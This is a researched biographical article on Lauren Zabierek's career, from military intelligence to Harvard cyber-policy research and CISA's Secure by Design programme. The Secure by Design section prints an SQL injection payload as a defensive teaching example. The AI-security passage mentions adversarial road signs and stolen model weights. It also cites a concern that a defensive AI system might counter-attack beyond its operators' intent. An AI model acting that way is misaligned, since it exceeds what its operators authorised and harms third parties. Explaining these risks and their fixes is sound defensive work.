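# Lauren Zabierek: a career from Air Force intelligence to Harvard, CISA and after

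## From Air Force intelligence to a cybersecurity company

Lauren Zabierek is an American cybersecurity policy specialist who began her career as an Air Force intelligence officer. She later ran a research project at Harvard University and helped lead Secure by Design, an initiative in which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, asks software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security.

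- US Air Force, intelligence officer: about 2002 or 2003 to about 2008 (inferred)
- Deloitte, consultant: about 2008 (inferred)
- National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), counterterrorism analyst: about 2009 to about 2015 (inferred, around a documented deployment in 2014)
- Recorded Future, a threat-intelligence company: about 2015 or 2016 to 2018 (inferred, around a documented date of June 2017)
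- Harvard Kennedy School, master's student: 2018 (inferred) to 2019 (documented)
- Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School, executive director of the Cyber Project: 2019 to 2022 (inferred from the dates on either side)
- CISA, senior adviser: January 2023 (documented) to 2025 (documented as over by August)
- Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and her own firm, LZX Consulting: since 2025 (inferred)

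Most of the inferred dates come from subtraction, because employers' biographies of Zabierek give lengths of service but hardly any years. The Institute for Security and Technology's biography, *Lauren Zabierek*, lists more than 22 years in national security, so counting back from 2025, she started in 2003 at the latest. McKeon (2017), in *Becoming an Analyst Part 1*, a page on Recorded Future's site, wrote that she felt inspired to serve after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so she probably did not start much earlier than 2002. From there, about five years in the Air Force, a short time in consulting and six years at the NGA end in 2014 or 2015. That fits a podcast interview, WE'RE IN!'s *Lauren Zabierek on “Sharing the Mic” to Foster Cyber Innovation*, in which she dated her final deployment to 2014. Any of these inferred dates could be off by a year or two.

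### Air Force, consulting and the NGA

Zabierek studied economics. She mentioned the degree in Forcepoint's *Secure by Design*, a podcast interview from her time at CISA, while arguing for transferable skills over early specialisation. The interview is also her fullest account of why she moved between jobs.

She spent about five years in the Air Force, where, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, she led three teams of airmen, civilians and contractors who produced geospatial intelligence, which is drawn from imagery and other data tied to places on Earth. Commanders used it to choose combat targets, support troops, and carry out rescue and relief work. She then joined Deloitte, where she handled strategy and performance management for the US Naval Research Laboratory. On the Forcepoint podcast, she summed up consulting as "I hate this", and she wanted to go back into government.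 Two biographies from her Harvard years, the National Security Institute's *Lauren Zabierek* and a shorter one from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, omit Deloitte, which gives the impression that she went straight from the Air Force to the NGA.

The NGA is the US intelligence agency that analyses imagery and location data. Zabierek worked for its Office of Counterterrorism for six years and completed three deployments to war zones, where, according to the Berkman Klein Center, she worked to identify and dismantle terrorist networks. Her biographies differ on where and when she deployed. Some say only "war zone", while the 2025 speaker page of BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, says "multiple deployments to Afghanistan". McKeon mentioned missions in Afghanistan right after mentioning the Air Force and did not name the NGA, which makes them sound like military service. But Zabierek dates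 her last deployment, in Afghanistan, to 2014, which fits her NGA years much better.

### Activity-based intelligence

At the NGA, she specialized in activity-based intelligence (ABI), a method that links events by place and time to find unknown people and networks. In Trajectory Magazine's *A Better Toolbox*, Dave Gauthier, the agency's ABI lead in 2012, traced the method to about 2004 to 2006, when analysts deployed to Iraq and Afghanistan began putting reports from every kind of source into one large database, although the reports had only a location in common.

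The older way of working suited the Cold War, when an analyst knew what a Soviet bomber looked like and roughly where to find it. Collectors pointed a sensor at the known target, specialists each worked through their own kind of data (images, intercepted signals, informants' reports), and somebody combined the results at the end. Atwood (2015), in *Activity Based Intelligence Revolutionizing Military Intelligence Analysis*, argued that this order of work fails against enemies who leave faint and fleeting traces. A specialist looking at one source discards a detail as insignificant, unaware that a colleague has another detail that would explain it.

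The intelligence agencies eventually agreed on a definition of ABI, which Atwood quotes. It describes ABI as an approach that uses several intelligence disciplines to analyse data on activities and transactions in order to "resolve unknowns, develop object and network knowledge, and drive collection".

An analyst does this by following four rules. "Georeference to discover" means tagging every item with a place and time when it is collected, whether or not anyone needs it yet. Gauthier compared this to a police fingerprint database, which holds prints for cases nobody has anticipated. "Integrate before exploitation" means laying the items from all sources over one another before any specialist studies one of them in depth. "Data neutrality" means that no source outranks another at the outset. The analyst considers an intercepted message that narrows a location only to a large city alongside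 an image with exact coordinates, but must still allow for how reliable each one is. "Sequence neutrality" means that old material counts as much as new, since a later event may explain an item that has lain unused for months. An earlier version of the list, in Trajectory Magazine in 2012, left out early integration, which Atwood includes, and instead counted the storing of analysts' knowledge as a rule.

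In an invented example, a roadside bomb goes off, and an analyst searches the database for everything recorded within 200 metres over the past month. The analyst finds aerial footage of a white van stopping there at three in the morning on two nights. Nobody had paid attention to the footage because a parked van is so ordinary. The van's stored track leads back to a walled yard across town. A search on the yard brings up a five-week-old informant's report about strangers in that district paying cash for batteries, and a mobile phone that was active both in the yard and at a house further north. The house isn't on any list of suspects, so the analyst asks for a drone to watch it, which is what the definition calls driving collection.

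The van and the phone may have been together for an innocent reason. Being in the same place is weak evidence until something else supports it, and a large enough database will always contain coincidences. Mark Lowenthal, who ran a training company for analysts, warned in Trajectory Magazine that they needed to learn what ABI cannot do so that they would not rely on it too heavily. Mitchell, Kenney and colleagues (2019) also raised privacy concerns in *Activity-Based Intelligence in Mixed Reality*, because the method requires huge collections of data about people. Gauthier's own example was the licence plate of every vehicle in Baghdad, and he accepted that most of them might never matter to anyone.

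To show how well ABI could work, Atwood relied on the chemical attack in Syria in August 2013. US agencies had gathered signs of the preparations in the three days before the attack, and Atwood suggested that ABI might have connected those signs in time, but this example is labelled as hypothetical. The article's claim that analysts could concentrate on the relevant 20 per cent of their data, instead of working through some 80 per cent of it, is also a forecast. Gauthier's statement that analysts had used the database to break up terrorist networks is better evidence, though it comes from the agency that was promoting the method.

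Zabierek taught ABI as an adjunct professor at the NGA's college, according to both the Institute for Security and Technology and the National Security Institute. If the inferred dates are right, she joined the agency a few years after analysts first developed the method in the field, and was there while the agency debated its definition and trained others to use it.

### Recorded Future

Zabierek left intelligence work reluctantly, because of a move to Boston. She told Forcepoint that the intelligence world had become her identity and that she had to work out who she was without it. She joined Recorded Future as its 56th employee; the company has since grown to more than a thousand. Christopher Ahlberg and Scott Donnelly hired her, although she had never worked in cybersecurity, because they thought she would learn.

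The company sells threat intelligence, which is information on who attacks computer systems, how and with what aims, gathered so that defenders can act on it. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *threat information* covers the raw material, such as technical traces of an attack, descriptions of attackers' methods and security alerts. NIST's *threat intelligence* entry reserves that term for material that has been analysed or enriched until it can inform a decision. *Cyber threat intelligence*, from the engineers' association IEEE, treats a list of malicious internet addresses as only data. An example of intelligence is a judgement about which attacker is likely to target a particular organisation, by what techniques, and what the organisation should therefore protect first.

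Attackers have several ways in. They may guess a password or trick an employee, or they may use a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that an attacker can exploit. The technical definition in NIST's *Vulnerabilities* speaks of a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. In plainer terms, somebody reads what they should not, alters what they should not, or stops the system from working. (Some of the definitions that NIST collects go wider and take in weak procedures as well as faulty code.)

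Suppose a shop's website copies whatever a visitor types in the search box straight into a database command. A visitor who types part of a command instead of a product name may be able to retrieve the customer list. From threat intelligence, the shop can learn who tends to try this and what an attempt looks like, but somebody still has to change the code to fix the flaw.

Zabierek's first job at the company was solutions engineer, a role that involves showing customers how a product could meet their needs. In one meeting somebody asked her about APT 29, an ordinary question for a threat-intelligence company, and she panicked. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's label for a skilled attacker who gets into a network and stays there. MITRE's *APT29* (2017), an entry in a US non-profit's public catalogue of attackers' methods, describes a group that has operated since at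 least 2008 and that governments link to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. The group reportedly broke into the systems of the Democratic National Committee from the summer of 2015. In April 2021, some years after Zabierek's meeting, the US and UK governments also blamed the SVR for the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached their victims through a software supplier. CISA's *Russian Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR) Cyber Operations*, an advisory from the same year, names government networks, think tanks and technology companies as the main targets.

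She drew two lessons from her time there. One was to learn everything she could. The other, as she told Forcepoint, was that "we can do this better as a country". She said this years later, when she was an official at the agency responsible for that improvement, and hindsight may have shaped her account. She didn't say in the interview exactly what the country was doing badly, but her research at Harvard, in which she argued for a shared national defence, gives a better idea.

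Her background was closer to the new job than she felt at the time. IEEE describes threat intelligence as national-security methods adapted to computer intrusions, with samples of malicious software instead of troop movements. But one part of ABI transfers badly, because the method depends on knowing where things happened and attackers online can fake their location. MITRE notes that the intruders in the SolarWinds operation used internet addresses from the victim's own country. An analyst of intrusions has to connect events by other means, such as a piece of malicious code that turns up in two places.

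By June 2017 McKeon was introducing her as a threat intelligence analyst. She became a senior intelligence analyst, managed other analysts and worked with the company's product and training staff. Accounts of her role in its government business differ. The National Security Institute and the Berkman Klein Center, both writing while she was at Harvard, call her "instrumental in building" the public-sector practice. In its later biography, the Institute for Security and Technology makes the stronger claim that she "established and managed" the public-sector team. TheBridge's *Lauren Zabierek*, a question-and-answer profile from the pandemic, gives her title as Senior Intelligence Analyst and Public Sector Team Manager, so she did manage the team. It is less clear whether she founded it alone.

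She also had to adjust to the lower stakes of civilian work. She told TheBridge that when she was just back from Afghanistan, she treated everything as a crisis until her boss, who had also served in a war zone, sat her down and said, "listen, bombs are not falling".

### The Kennedy School

Zabierek had meanwhile applied to the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government, without expecting to get in. The school accepted her, but she deferred for a year to help build up Recorded Future's business. She earned her mid-career master's degree in public administration in 2019.

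Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official and co-director of the school's Belfer Center, taught her cyber policy and operations. He asked what she planned to do after graduation, and she supposed she would go back to Recorded Future. Rosenbach told her to apply to run the Belfer Center's Cyber Project instead, saying she could do some research, build a reputation and a network, and then return to government. She told Forcepoint that she spent the whole day in shock, partly because her predecessor had a doctorate from Oxford. She applied and got the job.

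## Harvard, 2019 to 2022: the case for shared cyber defence

The Belfer Center is the Harvard Kennedy School's research centre for science and international affairs. Its Cyber Project studies how developments in cybersecurity will shape international conflict. According to the Center's annual report for 2021, Zabierek was the project's executive director and Rosenbach, who had recruited her, was its principal investigator. Her New America biography describes her job as running a research programme with students and non-resident fellows. In her final semester at Harvard she was also acting executive director of the whole Center.

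Others wrote much of the project's work. In 2021, the fellows Rob Knake and Tarah Wheeler published a study of what cybersecurity could learn from aviation safety, and Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, joined as a fellow. Zabierek and Selena Larson called for cybersecurity regulation of the water industry, and in two longer papers that year Zabierek examined how the United States should organise its defences and whether it could agree on any limits with Russia.

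### The collaborative defence paper

In August 2021, Zabierek, Bueno and colleagues argued in *Toward a Collaborative Cyber Defense and Enhanced Threat Intelligence Structure* that the United States was relying on institutions built for other jobs. The armed forces and intelligence agencies look for threats abroad, while homeland security bodies respond to emergencies that begin and end. Neither arrangement suits what the paper called "ambient cyber conflict", in which states and criminals attack constantly and many of the targets are private companies.

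Their main example was the SolarWinds operation. The attackers worked from inside American networks, where the military and the intelligence agencies may not operate. Two security companies each noticed something, three months apart, but at least one of the analysts thought the finding was too weak to report to the government. Zabierek knew this problem from her activity-based intelligence work at the NGA. They explicitly compared the problem to counterterrorism and took their motto, "it takes a network to defeat a network", from General Stanley McChrystal.

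They also interviewed people in federal agencies, state governments and companies, most of whom stayed anonymous. Company staff said they didn't know which agency to call. Many feared that going to the FBI would start an investigation, or that nobody would reply to whatever they sent to Washington. The states had "fusion centres", which pool information on threats, but law enforcement runs them, and in 2018 only 56 per cent named cybersecurity as a top priority.

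The paper proposed turning CISA's ten regional offices, which mostly gave advice, into Collaborative Defense and Analysis Centers. Each would have room for at least 50 people working around the clock, with government and industry analysts sitting side by side. Under this approach, called operational collaboration, government and companies work on threats together every day instead of only sharing information.

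Suppose an analyst from a power company notices an odd login on a maintenance server. Working alone, she would probably note it and move on. In a regional centre, she can ask the FBI agent at the next desk, who has seen the same internet address in another case. The water industry's representative checks with its utilities and finds two more logins. The centre reports this at the daily national briefing, and the other nine regions start looking for the same thing.

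The Belfer Center authors divided the work roughly like this:

- The National Cyber Director, a new post advising the president, would set priorities and settle disputes between agencies.
- An operational director at CISA would lead the network and choose shared missions, such as countering ransomware or protecting elections.
- Regional directors would make decisions about operations and staff in their own centres.
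- The FBI, CISA, other federal agencies, state fusion centres, large cities, companies and industry groups would send representatives, who could call on their home organisations for help.
- Lawyers for the government and for private firms would act as referees on legal questions.

They wanted CISA to leave the Department of Homeland Security and become an independent agency with its own intelligence arm, so that what companies needed to know could influence what the spy agencies collected. A second network, made up of machines, would automatically gather technical data, remove anything that identified people or organisations, and look for anomalies.

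The government was already building some of this. CISA was about to open a Joint Cyber Planning Office, where the authors wanted to place their operational director. An executive order from President Biden required federal technology contractors to share threat information with agencies. CISA also ran Automated Indicator Sharing, a voluntary system for exchanging technical traces of attacks. In 2018 it had only 219 private members, and users complained that the data came without enough context to be useful. The authors mainly proposed adding people in the regions who could supply that context.

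The plan is weakest between major incidents. "We do well during a major incident—it's the steady-state that is difficult", said one interviewee, who doubted that companies had a good enough business reason to cooperate the rest of the time. Krebs similarly said that people need a mission to rally around, as they had during elections. Most companies also have few analysts to lend to a regional centre. The paper itself argued against basing the network in the state fusion centres because many organisations could not afford to staff them. Ten regional centres would need fewer people, but a small water utility can't spare anyone for even one.

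They proposed making participation easier and more worthwhile. A single representative could speak for a whole industry in the region, and standing missions would give people a reason to take part. Companies would get wider protection from lawsuits, and the government would take over removing personal details from shared data. These measures address the legal fears and the paperwork better than the shortage of staff. The plan could also weaken privacy if personal details left a company before anybody removed them. They anticipated this risk and suggested that private sensors could anonymise the data locally, or that a non-profit could run the system.

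It is also unclear how voluntary the scheme could remain. Bryson Bort, one of the experts consulted for the paper, thought the government would have to compel organisations to share data as well as offer incentives. Zabierek and her co-authors supported a federal law requiring companies to report breaches but proposed keeping the wider data collection voluntary. They left most budget questions to officials.

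### Extending the idea to the Five Eyes

In *The New Frontier of Democratic Self-Defense*, an essay in the Winter 2022 issue of the *Journal of International Relations and Sustainable Development*, Zabierek then applied the same design to the Five Eyes, the long-standing intelligence partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their cyber agencies had begun to issue joint warnings, but Zabierek wanted a permanent "Five Eyes Cyber Collaborative" that would also include diplomats, police, the armed forces and civilian defenders. The five countries would take the place of the ten American regions, and their time zones would make it easier to keep watch around the clock.

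The members would also agree on rules for their own conduct. Zabierek proposed that their cyber espionage should only gather information, target only governments and militaries, and stay out of systems that people need to survive. If somebody found a member's malicious software in such a system, that state should admit responsibility and explain how to stop the software. These are demanding terms for an intelligence alliance, and she didn't say why its spy agencies would accept them.

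Her model was the European Union's Joint Cyber Unit, which was meant to coordinate the work of several existing EU bodies. She called it the tightest and most comprehensive example of international collaboration, but it was still a plan, so it was not yet evidence that such a body works. Australia already had joint cybersecurity centres in five locations, which was better evidence that the regional part was feasible.

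Zabierek raised most of the practical difficulties herself. She thought the collaborative might be "a relatively easy win", because the five countries already trusted one another, but she also expected it to be "incredibly resource-intensive" for countries that were short of cyber staff. She suggested rotating the leadership every two or three years, but had not settled whose budget would fund it. Including companies would be harder, because the Five Eyes already had trouble sharing secrets among themselves, and adding private firms from five legal systems would make that worse. Her fallback, as in the American plan, was to keep issuing prompt unclassified warnings to anyone without a clearance. Those warnings would be useful, but they are much closer to ordinary information sharing than to people working side by side.

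### Rules of the road with Russia

*US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) considered whether an agreement with the attacker was possible, whereas better defences do not require one. It came out in June 2021, two months before the paper on collaborative defence. Zabierek wrote the American half with Christie Lawrence and Miles Neumann, and Pavel Sharikov wrote the Russian half. The editors at Russia Matters, which commissioned the paper, kept the two teams from communicating so that their differences would show.

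The American authors used "rules of the road" to mean a list of things both countries would agree not to do in cyberspace, to prevent war, damage and deaths. They thought an agreement was in both countries' long-term interest. Their best evidence was NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attribute to Russian state hackers. The hackers aimed it mainly at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread to more than 60 countries, did an estimated $10 billion in damage and even hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company.

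Still, they argued that an agreement at that time would probably harm the United States, because it would restrict American options while giving Washington no good way to check what Moscow was doing. Robert Papp, a former CIA cyber official, said that "cyber verification is not the same as counting missiles". Arms control treaties rely on inspections, and neither government was likely to let the other inspect its cyber facilities.

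They set five conditions for successful negotiations and judged that the two countries met none of them:

1. Each side makes a "costly signal", a concession expensive enough to prove that it is serious. Russia might close its troll farms, for example.
2. Both agree in advance on a timetable and a list of topics.
3. The negotiators have equal rank and real authority at home.
4. There is a common standard of evidence for deciding who carried out an attack.
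5. Both understand what retaliation would be proportionate.

If those conditions were ever met, the authors wanted the two countries to agree a formal treaty, with the Senate's approval. It would ban certain attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, as well as tampering with ballots or election software. It would also ban all cyber activity, including spying, against nuclear power stations and nuclear weapons systems. Other espionage would remain legal because neither country would give it up. The authors knew this left a gap, since an intruder who has broken into a power grid to spy may need only a few more commands to shut it down.

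Sharikov agreed that a binding treaty was out of reach, but he wanted talks without preconditions. He proposed a military track for the threats that the two countries pose to each other and a separate diplomatic track for matters where they might cooperate, such as crime. He wanted to keep quarrels over political interference from holding up talks on the most dangerous threats. He also worried more than the Americans did that a cyber incident could lead to a shooting war. They hesitated to call that likely, since there had been no significant real case, and were more concerned about destructive software getting out of control.

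He wrote that Moscow should stop refusing to discuss cyber operations as a military matter, and that Washington should tone down its language. He objected to the American sanctions of April 2021 partly because they came with no clear conditions for lifting them, which gave Russia little reason to change its behaviour.

Sharikov has the stronger argument on preconditions, because two governments can hardly settle a standard of evidence or a scale of retaliation before they start talking to each other. But the two positions were closer in practice than they look. Zabierek and colleagues also recommended informal dialogue in the meantime, and one expert they interviewed suggested starting with signals that demand little of the sender rather than more demanding ones.

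Later that month, at a summit in Geneva, President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that Russia should not attack. The American authors had already warned that the official US list of 16 sectors was broad and might need narrowing. The Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye made the same complaint that October, in a response that Russia Matters commissioned for the debate.

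Nye (2021), in *US-Russian Cyber Stability Needs ‘Drunken Party’ Approach*, saw no need to wait for a treaty, which he thought nobody could verify. He argued from game theory that each player does better by cheating in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, but that tit for tat works best in the long run when the same players meet repeatedly. Informal norms help because they show both players where the limits are. During the Cold War, for instance, Washington and Moscow expelled each other's spies instead of executing them.

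His title compares the problem to a noisy party next door. A neighbour can't stop the music but can threaten to call the police if it gets too loud. He argues that the United States should likewise base its response on the amount of damage, whatever the method, and use sanctions or its own cyber operations when the damage is too great. It should also keep talking quietly, perhaps through intelligence channels.

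Nye's approach is more practical than a treaty that needs five conditions and a Senate vote, but it depends on the other side believing the threats. He admitted that the Biden administration had not yet established deterrence. The United States would also still have to identify the culprit before it retaliated.

Zabierek had some experience of the informal talks that all these authors favoured. The Belfer Center hosts the Elbe Group, which brings together former senior military and intelligence officials from the United States and Russia, normally twice a year. Diplomats call this a "Track 2" dialogue because the participants do not negotiate for their governments. At the group's 2019 meeting in Stockholm, which was mainly about cybersecurity, Zabierek raised concerns about malicious software and critical infrastructure. The members then publicly opposed creating or using weapons to attack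 such infrastructure. She took part again in 2021, online. According to her New America biography, she was the first woman in the group's cybersecurity discussions.

### #ShareTheMicInCyber

In June 2020, while running the Cyber Project, Zabierek co-founded a social media movement to draw attention to Black people working in cybersecurity. She told the podcast Data Security Decoded, in *Secure by Design, Secure by Default, Secure by Demand* (2025), that she got the idea from the Share the Mic Now campaign. She then saw that Camille Stewart, now Camille Stewart Gloster, had posted something very similar on Twitter, and messaged her.

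The movement eventually held five campaigns on Twitter and LinkedIn. Each paired Black practitioners with allies to start conversations about race and cybersecurity. In October 2021, the allies included Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, and Rob Joyce, who led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. More than 300 practitioners and allies took part in the first four campaigns, according to New America's *Passing the Mic* (2022), an article on the think tank's site that partly tells the founders' own story. The organisers also worked with R Street, another think tank, on an online database of Black cybersecurity professionals.

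The founders presented diversity as a matter of national security. One reason was the shortage of workers, which an industry makes worse when it overlooks qualified people. The collaborative defence paper had cited more than 500,000 open cybersecurity jobs in the United States. The founders also argued that racism produces biases that lead to technical weaknesses in products, and creates social divisions that hostile states exploit in propaganda. The staffing argument is the easiest to accept. The New America article cites an earlier piece for the claim about products but gives no example of a flaw caused by bias.

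The fourth campaign, on cooperation between government and companies, was also linked to Zabierek's other work. In a press release on Digital Journal (2021), Stewart said that grassroots movements could build the trust such cooperation needs. The companies in the collaborative defence paper had lacked that trust, although a conversation on Twitter is very different from handing over data about a breach.

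The organisers' figures for the campaigns' reach differ. The Belfer Center said the two campaigns of 2021 reached over 50 million people. New America reported over 100 million impressions for the first four campaigns combined, while Zabierek recalled in 2025 that a single campaign had over 100 million. Each appearance of a post on a screen counts as an impression, so one person can account for many. The fifth campaign, in October 2022, came after New America's total and might explain Zabierek's higher figure, or she may have remembered the total as the figure for one campaign. None of these figures measures how many people found a job or a promotion as a result.

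By then the founders had turned to policy research. New America launched a year-long fellowship with a $20,000 stipend, and the first class of seven started in December 2022. Fellows could write a research paper or do a practical project, such as building an assessment tool. New America's *Announcing the 2024 #ShareTheMicInCyber Fellows* (2024) introduced seven more fellows, and a third class followed in 2025. Michael Razeeq worked on a legal framework for states that want a civilian cyber corps. Others studied how cyberattacks affect women and designed an ingredients list for AI systems, like a nutrition label.

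By November 2025, Zabierek had said there were more than 21 fellows and promised to share news soon about the movement's "next evolution". It is unclear what came of that in 2026.

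## CISA, 2023 to 2025: making software companies responsible for security

Zabierek joined CISA in January 2023 as a senior policy adviser in its Cybersecurity Division. Six months later she told WE'RE IN! that the job let her look for problems across the division, the agency and the rest of government, then bring together people who might solve them. She called Secure by Design "one of the efforts" she was working on.

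Two of her other tasks got far less attention. The Institute for Security and Technology credits her with setting up the Cyber Response and Recovery Fund programme and leading an effort to improve operational collaboration across the agency. Congress had created the fund in 2021 to pay for help after a major cyberattack, and she was still finishing her work on it when she resigned in April 2025, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The collaboration project returned to the theme of her 2021 defence paper, but within a single agency. There is little public record of either task, so it is hard to judge how well they went.

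### Who led Secure by Design

Zabierek told Forcepoint that Secure by Design came from the National Cybersecurity Strategy, which the Biden White House published in March 2023, and from an article in *Foreign Affairs* by Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, and Eric Goldstein, who ran its cybersecurity division. CISA published the first guidance that April, three months after Zabierek arrived. One biography says that she "launched" Secure by Design, which gives her too much credit. The officials who introduced it in a CISA blog post were Bob Lord, a former security chief at Yahoo, Jack Cable, a security researcher, and a colleague identified there only as Grant.

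Her role grew after that. She appeared as an equal alongside Cable and Lord in *Three CISA Senior Advisers on Secure by Design*, a Lawfare podcast recorded after the guidance was updated in October 2023. CyberScoop later called her and Lord "two of the chief architects", and the Institute for Security and Technology says she "co-led" the work. Those descriptions seem about right, although Lord may have mattered most. When she and Lord resigned, somebody familiar with the programme told Cybersecurity Dive that losing him in particular would hurt it.

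### The three principles

The White House strategy was based on the view that users bear too much of the burden of security and that the companies best placed to reduce the risk should bear more. CISA and its partner agencies turned this view into three principles for software makers.

First, a maker should take ownership of its customers' security outcomes. Many products arrive with safe settings switched off, along with a "hardening guide" that explains how to switch them on. A hospital with forty products may have nobody with time to read forty guides. Zabierek told Forcepoint that makers should shorten these guides or get rid of them, test how customers really use a product, and warn customers about unsafe settings. The agencies wrote in the October 2023 guidance, reproduced in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Overview*, that makers should include protections at no extra charge,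 as carmakers do with seat belts.

The second principle is "radical transparency and accountability". For instance, a software maker might publish how many of its customers use strong authentication. It should also file complete records with the CVE Program, the public catalogue that gives each known software flaw a standard identifier. The agencies warned against treating a large number of entries as a bad sign, because a company that looks hard for flaws will find more.

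The third principle is to lead from the top. A security engineer usually can't delay a release or turn down a popular feature, so the agencies wanted executives to treat security as a business goal and to pay for it.

The October 2023 version kept these principles, but the document grew from 14 pages to 36 and the number of agencies behind it from 10 to 17. David A. Wheeler, of the Open Source Security Foundation, compared the two versions and found that most of the new material explained how to apply the principles. The agencies also added advice for buyers and admitted that small software makers might struggle. Wheeler thought some of the advice would be impractical for open-source projects, whose users often pay the developers nothing.

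Zabierek said the guidance was not a checklist, because companies needed room to choose their own methods. That flexibility made the guidance easier for companies to accept, but outsiders had more trouble telling whether a company was following it.

### Is AI just software?

The agencies also wrote in October that the principles apply to makers of AI systems. Two of Zabierek's colleagues, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring, had made that case in August 2023 in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that AI is a type of software, so its makers should start with existing security practices. For example, AI makers should use programming languages that prevent memory errors and make sure that loading a model file can't run an attacker's code.

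An attacker who wants a car's AI system to misread a road sign could alter the sign to fool the model, which is a problem specific to AI. The attacker could also break into the underlying computer through an ordinary flaw and change the model's output directly. Lai and Spring thought AI-specific defences matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. They accepted that some AI-specific problems would remain even then, and that engineers were still working out best practices for them.

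CISA then asked for comments. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, replied that the principles were a good foundation for traditional software but did not cover everything AI needs. In its *Response to CISA Request for Information on Secure by Design AI Software* (2024), the institute's policy team worried that spies or criminals would steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and remove its safeguards. It also worried that an AI system defending a network might counter-attack further than its operators intended. The team wanted developers to register large training runs, pass independent audits before releasing dangerous systems, and face strict liability if those systems caused or facilitated harm.

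They also proposed a technical solution in which each program would carry a mathematical proof that it meets a written specification, and the hardware would not run any program without such a proof.

The institute was right about the gap, because the first principle is about a maker's own customers, and somebody with stolen weights could attack people who never bought the product. Still, Lai and Spring's advice is the sensible place to start, since a thief may well get to the weights through an ordinary software flaw or a stolen password. The proof scheme is a much longer-term project, because a proof covers only what its specification states, and "does not help attackers" is very hard to specify formally.

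### The pledge

In May 2024, at the RSA Conference, a large annual gathering of the security industry, CISA launched a pledge to turn the principles into more specific commitments. It covers software and cloud services for businesses, but not consumer products or physical devices. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* sets out seven goals, which companies promise to work towards in good faith for a year:

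1. Get more customers to use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in.
2. Reduce default passwords, meaning those that every copy of a product shares.
3. Reduce at least one entire class of vulnerability, a family of flaws with the same cause.
4. Get more customers to install security patches, for instance through automatic updates.
5. Publish a policy that lets outside researchers test products and report flaws without fear of being sued.
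6. File accurate and timely CVE records, including the underlying cause of each flaw.
7. Give customers better evidence of break-ins, such as logs of who signed in and what they did.

SQL injection, the flaw in the shop's search box described earlier, is a good example for the third goal. SQL is the language of the database commands, and the shop builds its search command by joining pieces of text:

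`SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = '` + the visitor's text + `'`

A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a product name like `kettle` changes the command, which now ends in `name = '' OR '1'='1'`. Since 1 always equals 1, the database returns every product. With longer text, the visitor may be able to add a second request and read the customer list.

The quick fix is to block quotation marks in the search box, but the order-tracking page and the staff's stock report may build their commands the same way. In the October guidance, the agencies described this pattern, in which a maker repairs one input and researchers or attackers then find another route to the same kind of flaw.

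To remove this whole class of flaw, developers find every place where the program builds a command out of text and replace it with a parameterised query, such as `SELECT * FROM products WHERE name = ?`. The program sends the visitor's text separately, and the database treats it only as a value for the `?`. If a visitor enters `' OR '1'='1`, the database searches for a product with that name and finds nothing. Some parts of a command, such as the column to sort by, can't be supplied this way, so the developers let visitors choose only from a fixed list.

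They then put all database access through one shared library that accepts only safe queries, and set up an automatic check that rejects new code that bypasses it. Otherwise, a developer in a hurry could easily bring the flaw back.

The company could demonstrate progress by publishing an account of this work, with figures for the causes of its flaws over time. Say it reported three SQL injection flaws in the year before signing, nine while its developers were searching the old code, and one the year after. CISA would regard the work as a success despite the temporary increase, because the class shrank in the long run. The company could also publish the share of its database commands that go through the safe library, which would be closer to what CISA's outside advisers on its Cybersecurity Advisory Committee wanted. Their *Report to the CISA Director* (2024) suggested "measuring goodness",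 because tools that look for individual defects can't find every instance of a class.

However, companies choose which class of flaw to work on and which products to start with, so a company could choose one it had already nearly eliminated.

Even so, much of this work is overdue. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, Easterly pointed out that the non-profit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software defects in 2007, and that 10 of them were still on its 2024 list of the most dangerous weaknesses. Developers have known for years how to prevent these defects.

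The pledge had 68 signatories at its launch and 169 by July 2024, according to SIGNAL Media's *Implementing Security by Design*. CISA's advisers counted more than 200 that October, and Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reported about 300 by April 2025.

It is much harder to find out what the signatories did, because CISA does not verify or enforce the pledge and nobody else appears to have checked them against all seven goals. One version of CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* links to self-written reports from only ten companies, though others may have published theirs elsewhere.

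Some of these reports describe real changes. Snowflake, a data-storage company, said that by November 2025 it would block logins that rely on a password alone. But attackers had used stolen passwords to take data from many of its customers in 2024, which gave it another strong reason to act, so it is difficult to know how much the pledge contributed.

The number of signatures doesn't measure how much the pledge improved security. A company could sign when it already met every goal, or sign and then do very little. The count also gives a start-up the same weight as Microsoft, although a single change to Microsoft's default settings could protect far more people.

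### Secure by Demand and the lesson from cars

CISA also tried to get customers to push software companies for better security. Zabierek told Data Security Decoded that the companies said their customers weren't asking for more security, while customers said they wanted it but didn't know how to ask. The Secure by Demand guide gave customers questions for vendors, including whether secure authentication is on by default, whether the product uses memory-safe languages, and whether security logs cost extra.

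Suppose a hospital is choosing between two appointment systems and asks each vendor how it prevents SQL injection. The first says it scans its code every week and fixes whatever it finds. The second says all its database commands go through one safe library, and sends the hospital a public report on the change. The second answer is better because it deals with the cause, although the hospital still has to trust the vendor. Zabierek hoped that vendors would in turn ask their own suppliers the same questions, and so on down the supply chain.

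She often compared software with cars. She told WE'RE IN! that manufacturers in the 1950s and 1960s designed cars for speed and style, and that many people died in crashes. Then the campaigner Ralph Nader drew attention to unsafe designs, and Congress acted. Safety became part of a car's design and value, and deaths fell sharply over the following decades.

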